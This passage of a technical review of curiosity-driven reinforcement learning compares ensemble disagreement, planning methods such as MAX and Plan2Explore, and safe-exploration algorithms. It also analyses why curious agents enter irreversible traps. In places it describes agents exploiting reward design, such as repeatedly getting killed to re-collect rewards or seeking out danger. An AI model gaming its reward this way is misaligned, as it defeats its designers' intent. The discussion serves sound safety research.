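| Prediction error | 1% |

The two agents differed in their training method as well as their bonus. The prediction-error agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only the size of each reward. Disagreement is a known function of the action, so the disagreement agent could calculate directly how to change its action to increase its bonus. In a simulation of the same task, Pathak and colleagues trained agents on disagreement in both ways, and the direct method learned about ten times faster. Much of the gap between 67% and 1% may therefore come from the training method. But a prediction-error agent can't use the direct method in the same way, because its bonus depends on an outcome it has yet to observe.

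Without noise, disagreement has no clear advantage over prediction error. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, compared the two over eight runs per task, computing prediction error on inverse dynamics features. Agents using either reward covered about 90% of the possible states in Mountain Car and about 60% in a task with a simulated cheetah, and always reached the end of a maze.

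### Planning towards disagreement

Pathak and colleagues looked only a short way ahead when they used the direct method, because their models couldn't reliably predict long sequences. In their other experiments, the agent learned from bonuses it had already received. This is inefficient because it draws the agent back to places that may no longer be new, a problem Shyam and colleagues call over-commitment.

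MAX instead plans by using its models as a simulator. Each simulation starts from the current state and uses a randomly chosen model for each step. The agent trains a policy in this simulator to collect as much predicted disagreement as possible, follows it in the real environment, updates the models with the new data and plans again.

Shyam and colleagues tested MAX on a chain of 50 states, where the agent could move left or right and the two actions had swapped effects in about half of the states. MAX tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes. Two comparison methods had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes, but they were also designed to collect task reward, which MAX ignored.

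In a second comparison, where a simulated four-legged robot explored a U-shaped maze, planning mattered more than the choice between two measures of disagreement. With MAX, which plans, the robot reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. With the same measure but no planning, it had got only about halfway by then. An agent that planned with a simpler measure, the variance of the imagined paths, was slower than MAX but faster than either method without planning.

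When MAX plans, it doesn't account for what its models would learn from each visit, a flaw that Shyam and colleagues acknowledge. A plan to look at the lamp ten times would count the lamp's bonus ten times, although one or two looks would use it up. In the chain, MAX planned to go back and forth between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones. Frequent replanning reduces the problem but takes more computation.

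Sekar and colleagues extended planning to agents that see only images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, works in four steps:

1. A world model compresses each image into a short list of features and keeps a compact summary of what has happened so far.
2. Five small networks predict the features of the next image from this summary and an action. Their variance is the bonus.
3. The agent trains its exploration policy on thousands of sequences imagined by the world model, without generating any images.
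4. It acts in the environment, adds the results to its data and trains all the networks again.

The researchers let the agent explore without a task, then gave it a reward function for one, and it trained a new policy for that task in its imagination. They used 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a cheetah run, with a maximum score of 1,000 and three runs per task. The table compares average scores with no practice at the task and after a short period of practice. Some methods were tested on fewer than 20 tasks, so two columns cover only the eight tasks common to all methods.

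| Method | No practice, 20 tasks | No practice, 8 tasks | Some practice, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 637 | 644 |
| Prediction error, with planning | 489 | 442 | 538 |
| Disagreement, planning only one step | – | 227 | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | – | 172 | 210 |
| Random actions | 342 | 218 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 | 702 | 700 |

Disagreement without long-range planning did barely better than random actions when the agent had no practice. Prediction error with planning did almost twice as well, so planning mattered at least as much as disagreement here, as it did in the maze.

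Plan2Explore's lead over prediction error is also uneven across tasks. It did better in 12 of the 20 tasks and worse in eight, and a single task, swinging up a pendulum, accounts for half of its lead. Random actions beat it in four tasks. On average it reached 81% of the score of Dreamer, an agent that received the task reward from the start, though Sekar and colleagues describe its performance as almost matching Dreamer's.

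Plan2Explore's clearest advantage was flexibility. After Dreamer was trained to make the simulated cheetah run forward, it could do little else, while Plan2Explore also learned to run backward and flip in both directions from data it had gathered without a task. None of these environments contained added noise, so the results don't show whether Plan2Explore would ignore a noisy television.

### Noise while data are few

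Models make similar predictions about a noisy state only after training on enough data from it. Until then, noise and ignorance both produce disagreement, and the noise may be easier to reach. Shyam and colleagues observed this when they changed the state at one end of their chain so that chance alone decided whether the agent left it. The three models had been trained on different random outcomes there, so their predictions differed. This disagreement was right beside the starting point and outweighed the weaker uncertainty at the far end. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly.

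In the Mountain Car test by Hou and colleagues, the ensemble lost a third of its coverage when the agent could trigger noise. The ensemble that Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested worked despite noise in small grid worlds, but not with random photographs in video games. The size of the noise may explain the difference. A video frame contains thousands of pixels, and the more of them are random, the longer the models' total disagreement takes to fall below their disagreement about an unfamiliar but predictable place.

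The disagreement may also never reach zero. The figure of $0.25/n$ assumes that each model averages over all its data. If each model instead moves a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards every outcome it samples, its predictions keep wandering, and their variance levels off at

$$0.25\,\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

per random bit. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the static screen would keep a bonus of about 0.25 forever, three times that of an unread page. A learning rate that shrinks over time would remove this attraction, but it would also make the models slower to learn about places the agent discovers late.

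### Models that agree and are wrong

Mavor-Parker and colleagues split a model's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Variance is how much the prediction would change if the model had trained on a different sample. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all such samples. Disagreement between models estimates only the variance, so it leaves out noise, as intended, but also any error that all the models share.

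In the catalogue, for example, the models may all learn from a hundred pages that a page's bit is 1 about half the time, and may then predict 0.5 for every unread page. Their predictions for the 900 unread pages would agree almost perfectly, so the agent would leave without reading them. Different starting weights don't prevent this if every network generalises in the same way.

Pathak and colleagues see an advantage in a similar case. A robot arm playing with keys can't predict where each key will land, even though the keys follow ordinary physics. Rewarding prediction error would keep the arm playing with them. The models in an ensemble would all settle on the same blurred average, so their disagreement would fade and the arm would move on. That is useful if the models can't learn to predict the keys, but it also makes the agent give up on a pattern that better or longer training would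 reveal.

Shyam and colleagues expect anything difficult to learn to cause disagreement between the models, which leads the agent to collect more data about it. This holds only when the difficulty affects the models differently. If all the models are too small to represent a pattern, they can make the same mistake, which produces no disagreement.

### The cost of several models

A small ensemble can also agree by chance. If five models each guess 0 or 1 at random for an unread page, all five give the same answer one time in 16, so about 60 of the catalogue's 1,000 pages would carry no bonus. Larger ensembles make this rarer but need more computation. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX outperformed the paper's own single-model method only with 16 or more models, and the main comparisons used ensembles of 32. According to the paper, one vision model for a robot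 can occupy a whole graphics processor, so an ensemble could need as many processors as it has members.

Plan2Explore reduces the computation needed by training one large world model and adding only five small networks. But these networks all receive the same summary of the past, so none of them can account for a detail the world model leaves out. This increases the risk of shared mistakes. Pathak and colleagues tried to save computation by using a single network and randomly switching off some of its units to vary its predictions. This did worse than a true ensemble in Atari games with sticky actions.

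Mazzaglia and colleagues replace the ensemble with a single model that predicts a hidden variable describing the next state, then updates that prediction after seeing the state. The agent receives a bonus based on the size of the change. In the cheetah task, this method covered about 73% of the states, compared with 60% for disagreement, and it matched or beat Plan2Explore in further tests. They also report that it resists noise. But in principle, a hidden variable that recorded each die roll would change at every roll, so this resistance depends on what the model learns to store. The agent also has to act before it can calculate the bonus.

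Disagreement is also harder to use with world models, because the features the networks predict keep changing during training. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to train a driving agent without task rewards. It partly addresses this problem by preventing the ensemble's training from altering the world model. Its networks also predict probabilities for 32 categories in each of 32 variables, so they can represent several distinct outcomes instead of averaging them.

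*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes a novelty-seeking Dreamer agent misled by a few dimensions of its world model's learned description that changed every time. States kept seeming new to the agent without leading it to explore more. A separate bonus for information gain improved exploration in predictable worlds but had trouble when the placement of walls or obstacles changed at random.

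## Why curious agents enter dangerous and irreversible states

The bonuses described so far give an agent very different rewards for watching the coin, the static screen and the catalogue, but none of them accounts for the danger of the trapdoor. Prediction error, visit counts, information gain, learning progress and disagreement depend only on what the agent observes, predicts or believes, and their formulas contain no term for damage or for being unable to return. An agent that steps into an unfamiliar room earns the same bonus whether the door behind it stays open or locks.

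### Harm, irreversibility and traps

Harm is damage to something that someone values, such as the agent, its surroundings or the people in them. The standard for harm has to come from outside the curiosity bonus, usually through the task reward. A step from one state to another is irreversible if no course of action leads back, so irreversibility can be defined without such a standard.

A robot that bumps into a chair and loses a few seconds does minor, reversible harm. Peeling the protective film off a new screen is irreversible but harmless. Falling down a staircase may be both harmful and irreversible.

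A trap is a set of states from which the agent can't reach the rest of the world. A room behind a trapdoor is a trap if the agent can't get back out, even if the room is large and full of things to learn.

An environment without traps is ergodic. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call an environment ergodic if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other with probability 1. Some writers use the word more strictly, for environments where every policy eventually does so. Many video games are ergodic only because they restart after a game over.

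Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, which rules out mistakes that can't be undone. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is riskier than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real world, where some mistakes are permanent.

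### What a curious agent loses by dying

In ordinary training, the agent receives a signal when an episode ends, and its return stops there. If the curiosity bonus is never negative, an agent that dies loses every bonus it could still have earned. This makes the agent cautious even without an explicit penalty for dying.

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal in their large-scale study because it reveals part of the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well if it earns 1 point for every step it stays alive. At a discount factor of 0.99, surviving forever is worth 100 points, and an agent that dies loses all future points. If every reward were negative instead, the same signal would lead the agent to end the game as fast as possible.

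Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted bonus that the agent expects from state $s$ onwards, $s'$ the state it would reach by surviving, and $s_0$ the start of the game. If the step itself earns the same bonus either way, then

$$\text{cost of dying} = \begin{cases}\gamma V(s') & \text{with the signal}\\ \gamma\big[V(s') - V(s_0)\big] & \text{without it}\end{cases}$$

Without the end-of-episode signal, an agent that dies continues from the start state $s_0$, so it loses only the difference between the value of the state it was in and $V(s_0)$. In Breakout, losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. $V(s_0)$ is therefore low, and the agent does best by keeping the ball in play.

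This protection works only if the start of the game is already familiar. Early in training, the start is as new as anything else, so an agent that dies loses almost no expected reward. In a game that generated a new level after every death, $V(s_0)$ could be higher than $V(s')$, and the agent would then earn more reward by dying as soon as the current level became familiar. Burda and colleagues did not test such a game, but under the formula an agent would have no reason to stay alive in one.

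In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues defend removing the end-of-episode signal with the example of an imagined player, Alice, who suspects that a difficult manoeuvre leads to a secret room. If she placed no value on anything after a game over, she might never risk the attempt. In reality, if she fails, she loses the time she needs to replay the beginning.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with only a curiosity bonus found more rooms when their return included bonuses earned after death than when it stopped at death. One run that also used a longer planning horizon found 21 rooms. Exploration thus improved partly because dying carried a smaller penalty, which is harmless in a game that restarts.

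Burda and colleagues stopped counting future score at a game over, because otherwise an agent could find a reward near the start, get itself killed on purpose and collect the reward again, endlessly. Their agent therefore adds two value estimates, one for the score up to a game over and one for curiosity rewards that continue past it. When agents pursued both, counting curiosity rewards past death still helped them find more rooms, but by a smaller margin than when they pursued curiosity alone.

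A robot that destroys itself can't restart from a familiar state, so the designer has to decide what value to assign to what follows its destruction. Choosing zero would bring back the end-of-episode signal. The robot can't learn the value from experience, because its experience ends at the first fatal mistake. It would need a simulator, records from other robots or a warning from a designer.

### Lingering near deadly objects

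Burda and colleagues noticed that their distillation agents often kept playing with dangerous objects after collecting all the game rewards they could reliably get. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents playing Pitfall! behaved similarly.

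One tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they appear less often in the agent's data than safe ones. For example, if the agent can stand on a safe ledge for 100 steps per visit, but danger limits it to two steps beside a skull, the ledge will appear in its data 50 times as often after the same number of visits. A count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ would then be about seven times as high beside the skull as on the ledge.

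The bonus in a single episode fits this explanation. As the agent crossed 17 rooms, four peaks in its bonus coincided with losing a life and eight with a narrow escape from an enemy. The bonus also peaked when the agent passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object, so danger was only one source of unfamiliar experience.

The timing of the habit suggests a second cause. When the agent dies, it loses whatever score it still expected to earn in the episode. After it has collected every reward it knows how to get, that amount is close to zero, so the score no longer gives it a reason to be careful.

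The evidence is limited because the researchers described this behavior without reporting how often it occurred or comparing the agents with ones that had no bonus. Jumping over a skull repeatedly also takes skill, so the agents sought out danger but mostly survived it. A less skilled agent with the same bonus might die more often.

### Deliberate exploration compared with random actions

A curious agent can be more dangerous than one that acts at random, for the same reason that it is more useful. An agent acting at random almost never completes a particular long sequence of moves, whether that sequence leads to a goal or to a fatal fall. A bonus that steadily leads the agent into unfamiliar states makes both outcomes far more likely.

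*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns that strategies which explore coherently over long periods could have "even greater potential for harm" than random actions, but it offers no experiment to test this possibility. Which kind of exploration is more dangerous depends on where the hazard is. An agent that takes a random step one time in ten will soon fall off a narrow cliff path, whereas an agent that plans its route might cross safely. Deliberate exploration adds most to the danger when the hazard is far away or takes several coordinated steps to reach.

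Older methods aren't designed to avoid danger either. R-MAX assumes that untried actions yield the maximum reward, so it treats a fatal action it hasn't tried as promising. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

They also ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. But an agent rewarded only for information would compare how much it could learn from each, and it might well learn more from a live tiger. Such an agent could correctly predict that tigers bite and still choose the tiger, because its reward includes no penalty for being bitten.

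An agent rewarded for prediction error earns no bonus from a danger it can predict perfectly. It is attracted to dangers it doesn't yet understand, where a warning would be most useful.

### When to go through the trapdoor

The test world shows how far planning ahead can protect an agent rewarded for information. Suppose the catalogue has ten unread pages, each worth 1 bit and taking one step to read. The room behind the trapdoor is worth $X$ bits, with anything the agent would learn later in the room already discounted. The agent knows it can't come back, and its discount factor is 0.9.

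If it reads $k$ pages and then enters, its expected return is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}0.9^i + 0.9^k X = 10 + 0.9^k\,(X-10)$$

When $X$ is above 10, the second term is positive and shrinks with every page the agent reads, so the agent should enter immediately. When $X$ is below 10, the term is negative, and the agent should read all ten pages first. The table compares these plans with never entering.

| Bits behind the door | Enter at once | Read ten pages, then enter | Read ten pages, never enter |
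|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 6.5 |

In every row, entering last is better than never entering. Once the agent has read the pages, it loses nothing by going through the door, and even a little information behind it is a gain.

The threshold of 10 bits equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving 1 bit per step forever. It depends on the discount factor and not on the number of pages, so it would still be 10 with a thousand pages but would rise to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that looked only one step ahead would enter at once if it expected more than 1 bit from its first look at the room. Looking further ahead therefore delays entry but doesn't prevent it.

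More generally, when the gains outside are falling, the agent should enter the room as soon as the next gain is smaller than $(1-\gamma)X$, even if the outside world never runs out of information. If the only thing outside were the coin, whose gains keep shrinking, and the room held 1 bit, the agent would flip the coin about five times and then enter.

The static screen protects an agent that seeks prediction errors from the trapdoor. The agent earns a reward of 50 each time it looks at the screen, so looking forever is worth 500 at a discount factor of 0.9. It would go through the trapdoor only if it expected more than that on the other side. An agent that ignores noise has no such reason to stay, so removing the attraction to noise can make an agent enter a trap sooner.

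So far the agent has known that the door is one-way. Now suppose that $X$ is 5 and the agent gives a probability $p$ to the door being one-way, with a return taking no extra step if it isn't. Looking inside first and then reading the pages is worth 10.9 if the agent can return, and 5 if it can't. Reading first is worth 8.3 either way. The agent should look inside first whenever

$$10.9 - 5.9\,p > 8.3$$

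which holds for any $p$ below about 44%. An agent that thought there was a 40% chance of losing the rest of the world would still go straight in.

A designer can penalize being trapped by subtracting $C$ from the task reward. If curiosity has weight $\beta$, an agent that has read all the pages will stay out only if it expects $C$ to exceed $\beta X$. But the agent has to expect the penalty before ever receiving it, and it has little basis for that expectation when nobody has seen the room.

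### Do knowledge-seeking agents avoid traps?

Orseau and colleagues claim that their Kullback-Leibler agent, which earns reward only for changes in its beliefs, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The trapdoor calculation shows when to expect this behavior.

If a trap ends all learning, $X$ is zero. An agent that knows this has a reason to avoid the trap as long as there is anything left to learn outside it. This covers many of the worst cases, since a destroyed agent learns nothing. Such an agent can protect itself without a separate reward for survival.

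A curious agent has an incentive to avoid traps that would stop it from learning, but this protection fails if the trap is more informative than the world outside, or if the agent doesn't recognise it as a trap. It also fails once the agent has learned everything else, because an empty trap and the world outside then both offer zero bits of information, and the agent gets no extra reward for staying out. If the trap harms people or property without stopping the agent from learning, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

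When the agent enters an irreversible state also depends on how it values future information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives the agent a finite lifetime and adds up the information it receives until the end. With 11 steps left, ten pages to read and a room behind the trapdoor that takes one step to inspect, the agent would read every page and use its last step to go through the trapdoor. Even if the room held 50 bits, the agent would have no reason to enter earlier, because without discounting, information is worth the same whenever it arrives.

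A shorter horizon removes the protection. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that pursues a task reward but sometimes sets out on "expeditions" to gather information. Its way of exploring comes from the Kullback-Leibler agent, but without that agent's long horizon. Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$ and chooses the most informative one of each length. A one-step expedition counts only what the agent learns in the next step. If the trapdoor is expected to yield 2 bits and a page only 1, Inq chooses the trapdoor for that expedition, because the calculation leaves out everything it could have learned later.

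### Optimality in the limit

The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues proves that, under fairly general conditions, no agent can both avoid traps and learn to do as well as possible in every world. The result applies to every agent that explores enough to meet a certain guarantee, with or without a curiosity bonus.

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any rule whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. It may depend on the whole history, it may change over time, and it never restarts. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h_{<t}$, is the expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

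$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \cdots}\right]$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the reward at step $k$. The theorem's first premise is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1, where $V^*_\nu$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from that point. In other words, whatever world the agent is in, it ends up acting almost perfectly.

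This standard compares the agent's reward only with what it could still earn, so an agent in a trap where every action earns zero counts as optimal. Regret is a stricter standard that compares the agent's reward with what it could have earned from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed to keep regret low in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them, and the theorem shows that the more lenient standard is dangerous too.

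Agents that meet the premise exist. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided that it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. It manages this by exploring less and less often without ever stopping for good. The probability that it follows an expedition of length $m$ at any step is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap of

$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

An expedition of length $m$ can have started at any of $m$ recent times, so the caps for that length add up to $1/(m(m+1))$. Over all lengths, the caps add up to 1, so the total probability of exploring can't exceed 1. Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring tends to zero.

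The second premise, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, requires only that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. A value approaching 1 would mean receiving nearly the maximum reward at nearly every future step that matters to the agent. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it also goes through stretches with less. Without this premise, an agent that had reached permanent near-maximum reward could safely stop looking for something better.

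An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring and a computable plan would cause the event from there within a fixed number of steps, with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. By the theorem, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a world without heaven, with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

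### Why such an agent tries everything

The core of the proof is a lemma that the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the situation for trying it keeps recurring. The simplest case is a one-step plan, such as pressing a red button.

1. Suppose the button is always within reach, but the agent presses it only twice in its entire existence.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the third press. After that press, every reward is 1 forever. If a program can compute the true environment, it can compute this one by also counting presses.
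3. The agent never presses the button a third time, so it would observe and do exactly the same things in both environments.
4. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, so neither does its value in the imagined one. But there, the best policy is to press the button, and its value is 1.
5. The agent's shortfall in the imagined environment therefore never disappears. This contradicts the premise that the agent becomes optimal in every computable environment.

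The same argument works for any number of presses, so the agent must keep pressing forever. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans with several steps, one step at a time.

If each attempt at a plan causes an event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that the event hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent never stops trying, so the chance that the event hasn't happened tends to zero.

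An agent that goes through a trapdoor even once cannot return. But an agent that never went through would be ignoring a computable environment in which paradise lies on the other side. It therefore has to go through eventually, unless the door becomes inaccessible first.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". They deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The proof works for any definition because it covers every event.

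Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it before it happens. An agent acting in the physical world with normal abilities could almost always find some way to destroy itself, so losing every such opportunity would mean losing much of what it can do. They compare this with a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-harm. The term doesn't suit every case, since a chess program has no way to destroy itself but is no less capable as a result.

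However, the theorem doesn't distinguish between severe incapacity and good protection. A factory robot whose designers had made every fatal action physically impossible would also count as incapacitated, even if it still did its job perfectly. The theorem also applies to events that everyone wants, which must likewise either happen or become inaccessible.

A second theorem covers agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal. Their shortfall has to disappear only on average over time, so they may make serious mistakes forever if the mistakes become rare enough. This class includes BayesExp, which explores whenever the expected information gain is above a falling threshold, and a Thompson sampling agent, which repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

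For weakly optimal agents, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the agent has the opportunity to cause it in some lasting share of all steps. A door that opens at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on does not qualify, because it opens infinitely often but in a share of steps that shrinks to zero. A strongly optimal agent must eventually go through such a door, but the second theorem does not settle whether a weakly optimal one will.

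### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't give a time by which the agent will be destroyed, so it may have no practical consequences for a machine with a limited working life. For example, an agent might take a dangerous action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, with each such action destroying it 1% of the time. It will eventually be destroyed with probability 1. But it takes the action only about 21 times in its first billion steps, so its chance of surviving them is about 81%. That chance falls to one half only after roughly $10^{30}$ steps.

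Curious agents can also enter irreversible states quickly. Cohen and colleagues ran Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent in 10-by-10 mazes, where each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The agents explored until they fell into the traps. During an expedition or a burst of exploration, Inq and BayesExp maximise information alone, so even a large known penalty doesn't affect their choice. Cohen and colleagues designed these mazes to be dangerous, so we can infer little from the results about how soon an agent would come to harm in a more ordinary place.

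Another objection is that the agent has to become optimal in every computable world, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow or where a third press of a button brings paradise. The proof depends on such worlds, but people dismiss them without testing, and an agent with good prior knowledge could do the same. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although this meant he could never settle the question.

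Excluding absurd worlds doesn't fully remove the dilemma. An agent may be reasonably unsure whether an unfamiliar chemical is a useful solvent or an explosive. If the only way to find out is an experiment that might destroy the agent, it must either accept the risk or do without the knowledge. The theorem's conclusion about every possible event depends on the broad class of worlds, but an agent can face the trade-off between learning and survival in a narrower class too.

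An agent does not have to be asymptotically optimal. AIXI, which maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, is not, and it may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives no reward until an unknown date and a reward of 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to that date never coming.

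At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once and otherwise returning to the first action is worth

$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

which is more than the 0.5 it gets by never trying. Now suppose that it tries the second action at step 100 and receives nothing. It then puts the probability that the date will never come at no less than 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 0.456, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to pay at step 500, it will never find out.

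Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But whether it stops at the right time depends entirely on its prior beliefs. An agent that is too confident that an unfamiliar action is safe may try it and be destroyed, while one that is too pessimistic may never explore, like the agent in Aslanides's maze that stayed in its corner because it expected traps that weren't there.

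## Exploring without entering dangerous states

A designer can keep the curiosity bonus unchanged but restrict where the agent may collect it, or have someone else do the risky part of the exploration. An agent limited in either way no longer tries everything, so it is no longer optimal in the sense that Cohen and colleagues proved leads to destruction or incapacity.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by whether the agent could get home. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $s_T$. Its way of exploring is safe at level $\delta$ if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

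$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent reaches home from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the world. An agent that is sure a way back exists can still get stuck if it doesn't know whether that way is up or to the left, because it may choose wrongly.

A list of safe places isn't enough either, because the risk can depend on how often the agent visits a place. A rope bridge that breaks on 1% of crossings will probably survive one crossing but not a hundred.

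Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check:

1. The agent averages over the worlds it considers possible and subtracts a penalty wherever it is unsure what an action will do.
2. In this averaged world, it finds the policy with the best chance of getting home.
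3. It looks for the policy that collects the most exploration bonus while keeping the estimated chance of return above $\delta$.
4. It takes one step, updates its beliefs and starts again.

If a move succeeds with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$, about twice the size needed for safety in the tests. The agent therefore rejects some moves that are safe enough. Step 3 works with any exploration bonus, so a designer could add the restriction to most of the curious agents described so far.

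Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in a crater. It received a bonus for reducing uncertainty about the height of the ground. The table shows how much the entropy of its height map fell in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
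|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious restricted rover learned more than twice as much. Among the restricted rovers, though, more cautious ones learned less. The one with a 70% requirement learned almost five times as much as the one with a 98% requirement. With a requirement of 100%, safe exploration was impossible. Moldovan and Abbeel give a single figure for each setting, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

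The required chance of return also applies to each decision separately. An agent that took an independent 2% risk at each of 35 decisions would have about a 51% chance of getting stranded.

In the trapdoor example, suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being recalled at each step and must have at least an 80% chance of being able to return. It can't go through immediately, because there would then be a 90% chance that it was on the wrong side when recalled. But it can plan to go through on the 16th step, since there is an 81% chance that the recall comes before then. It never goes through, because it makes a new plan after every step and each plan puts the door off again. An agent that planned once and kept to the plan would go through on the 16th step if it hadn't been recalled by then.

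A way back also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. A rover that drives over valuable equipment and returns home has met the requirement.

### Expanding a known safe region

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds a separate condition for harm. Every state has a safety value that the agent doesn't know in advance, and the agent must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold $h$. It can measure a state's safety value only by visiting that state, and the measurements are noisy.

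The agent can judge states it hasn't visited because the method assumes that safety changes gradually. If the value at one spot is at least 5, the threshold is 2, and the value can't change by more than 1 per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. In general, a state $s$ counts as safe if some state $s'$ in the known safe region satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

where $l(s')$ is a cautious estimate of the value at $s'$, $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change, and $d$ is the distance between the two states. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and a margin of error for each state.

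Before entering a new state, the agent checks that it can get there and back without leaving the safe states. It then looks for places where a favorable measurement would prove more states safe, and goes to the one it is most uncertain about.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, it finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The proof requires a safe starting region, a correct value of $L$ and exact knowledge of where each action leads.

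They tested the method with terrain data from the same part of Mars, on an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover started on a plain between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. In 525 rounds, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move.

Each part of the method proved necessary:

- A rover that didn't check for a way back quickly reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target.
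- A rover that ignored the safety threshold crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- A rover that simply measured the most uncertain safe spot stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The experiment supports the method more strongly than it supports the theorem. The researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to this kind of terrain and used narrower margins of error than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reported run.

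If the agent knows that the trapdoor is one-way, the return check keeps it out no matter how much it could learn on the other side. If it wrongly believes that the door opens from both sides, only the safety value can protect it. That value may not help, because the method assumes there are no sudden changes, and the floor can be solid right up to the edge of a trapdoor.

### Curiosity about safety

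Measuring the most uncertain place isn't always the best way to find out what is safe. A very uncertain place may have noisy measurements, or it may reveal little about anywhere else. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, therefore reward information about safety directly. Let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if option $z$ is safe and 0 if it isn't. The value of measuring option $x$ is

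$$I(x;z) = H\big[\Psi(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_y\Big[H\big[\Psi(z)\mid x,y\big]\Big]$$

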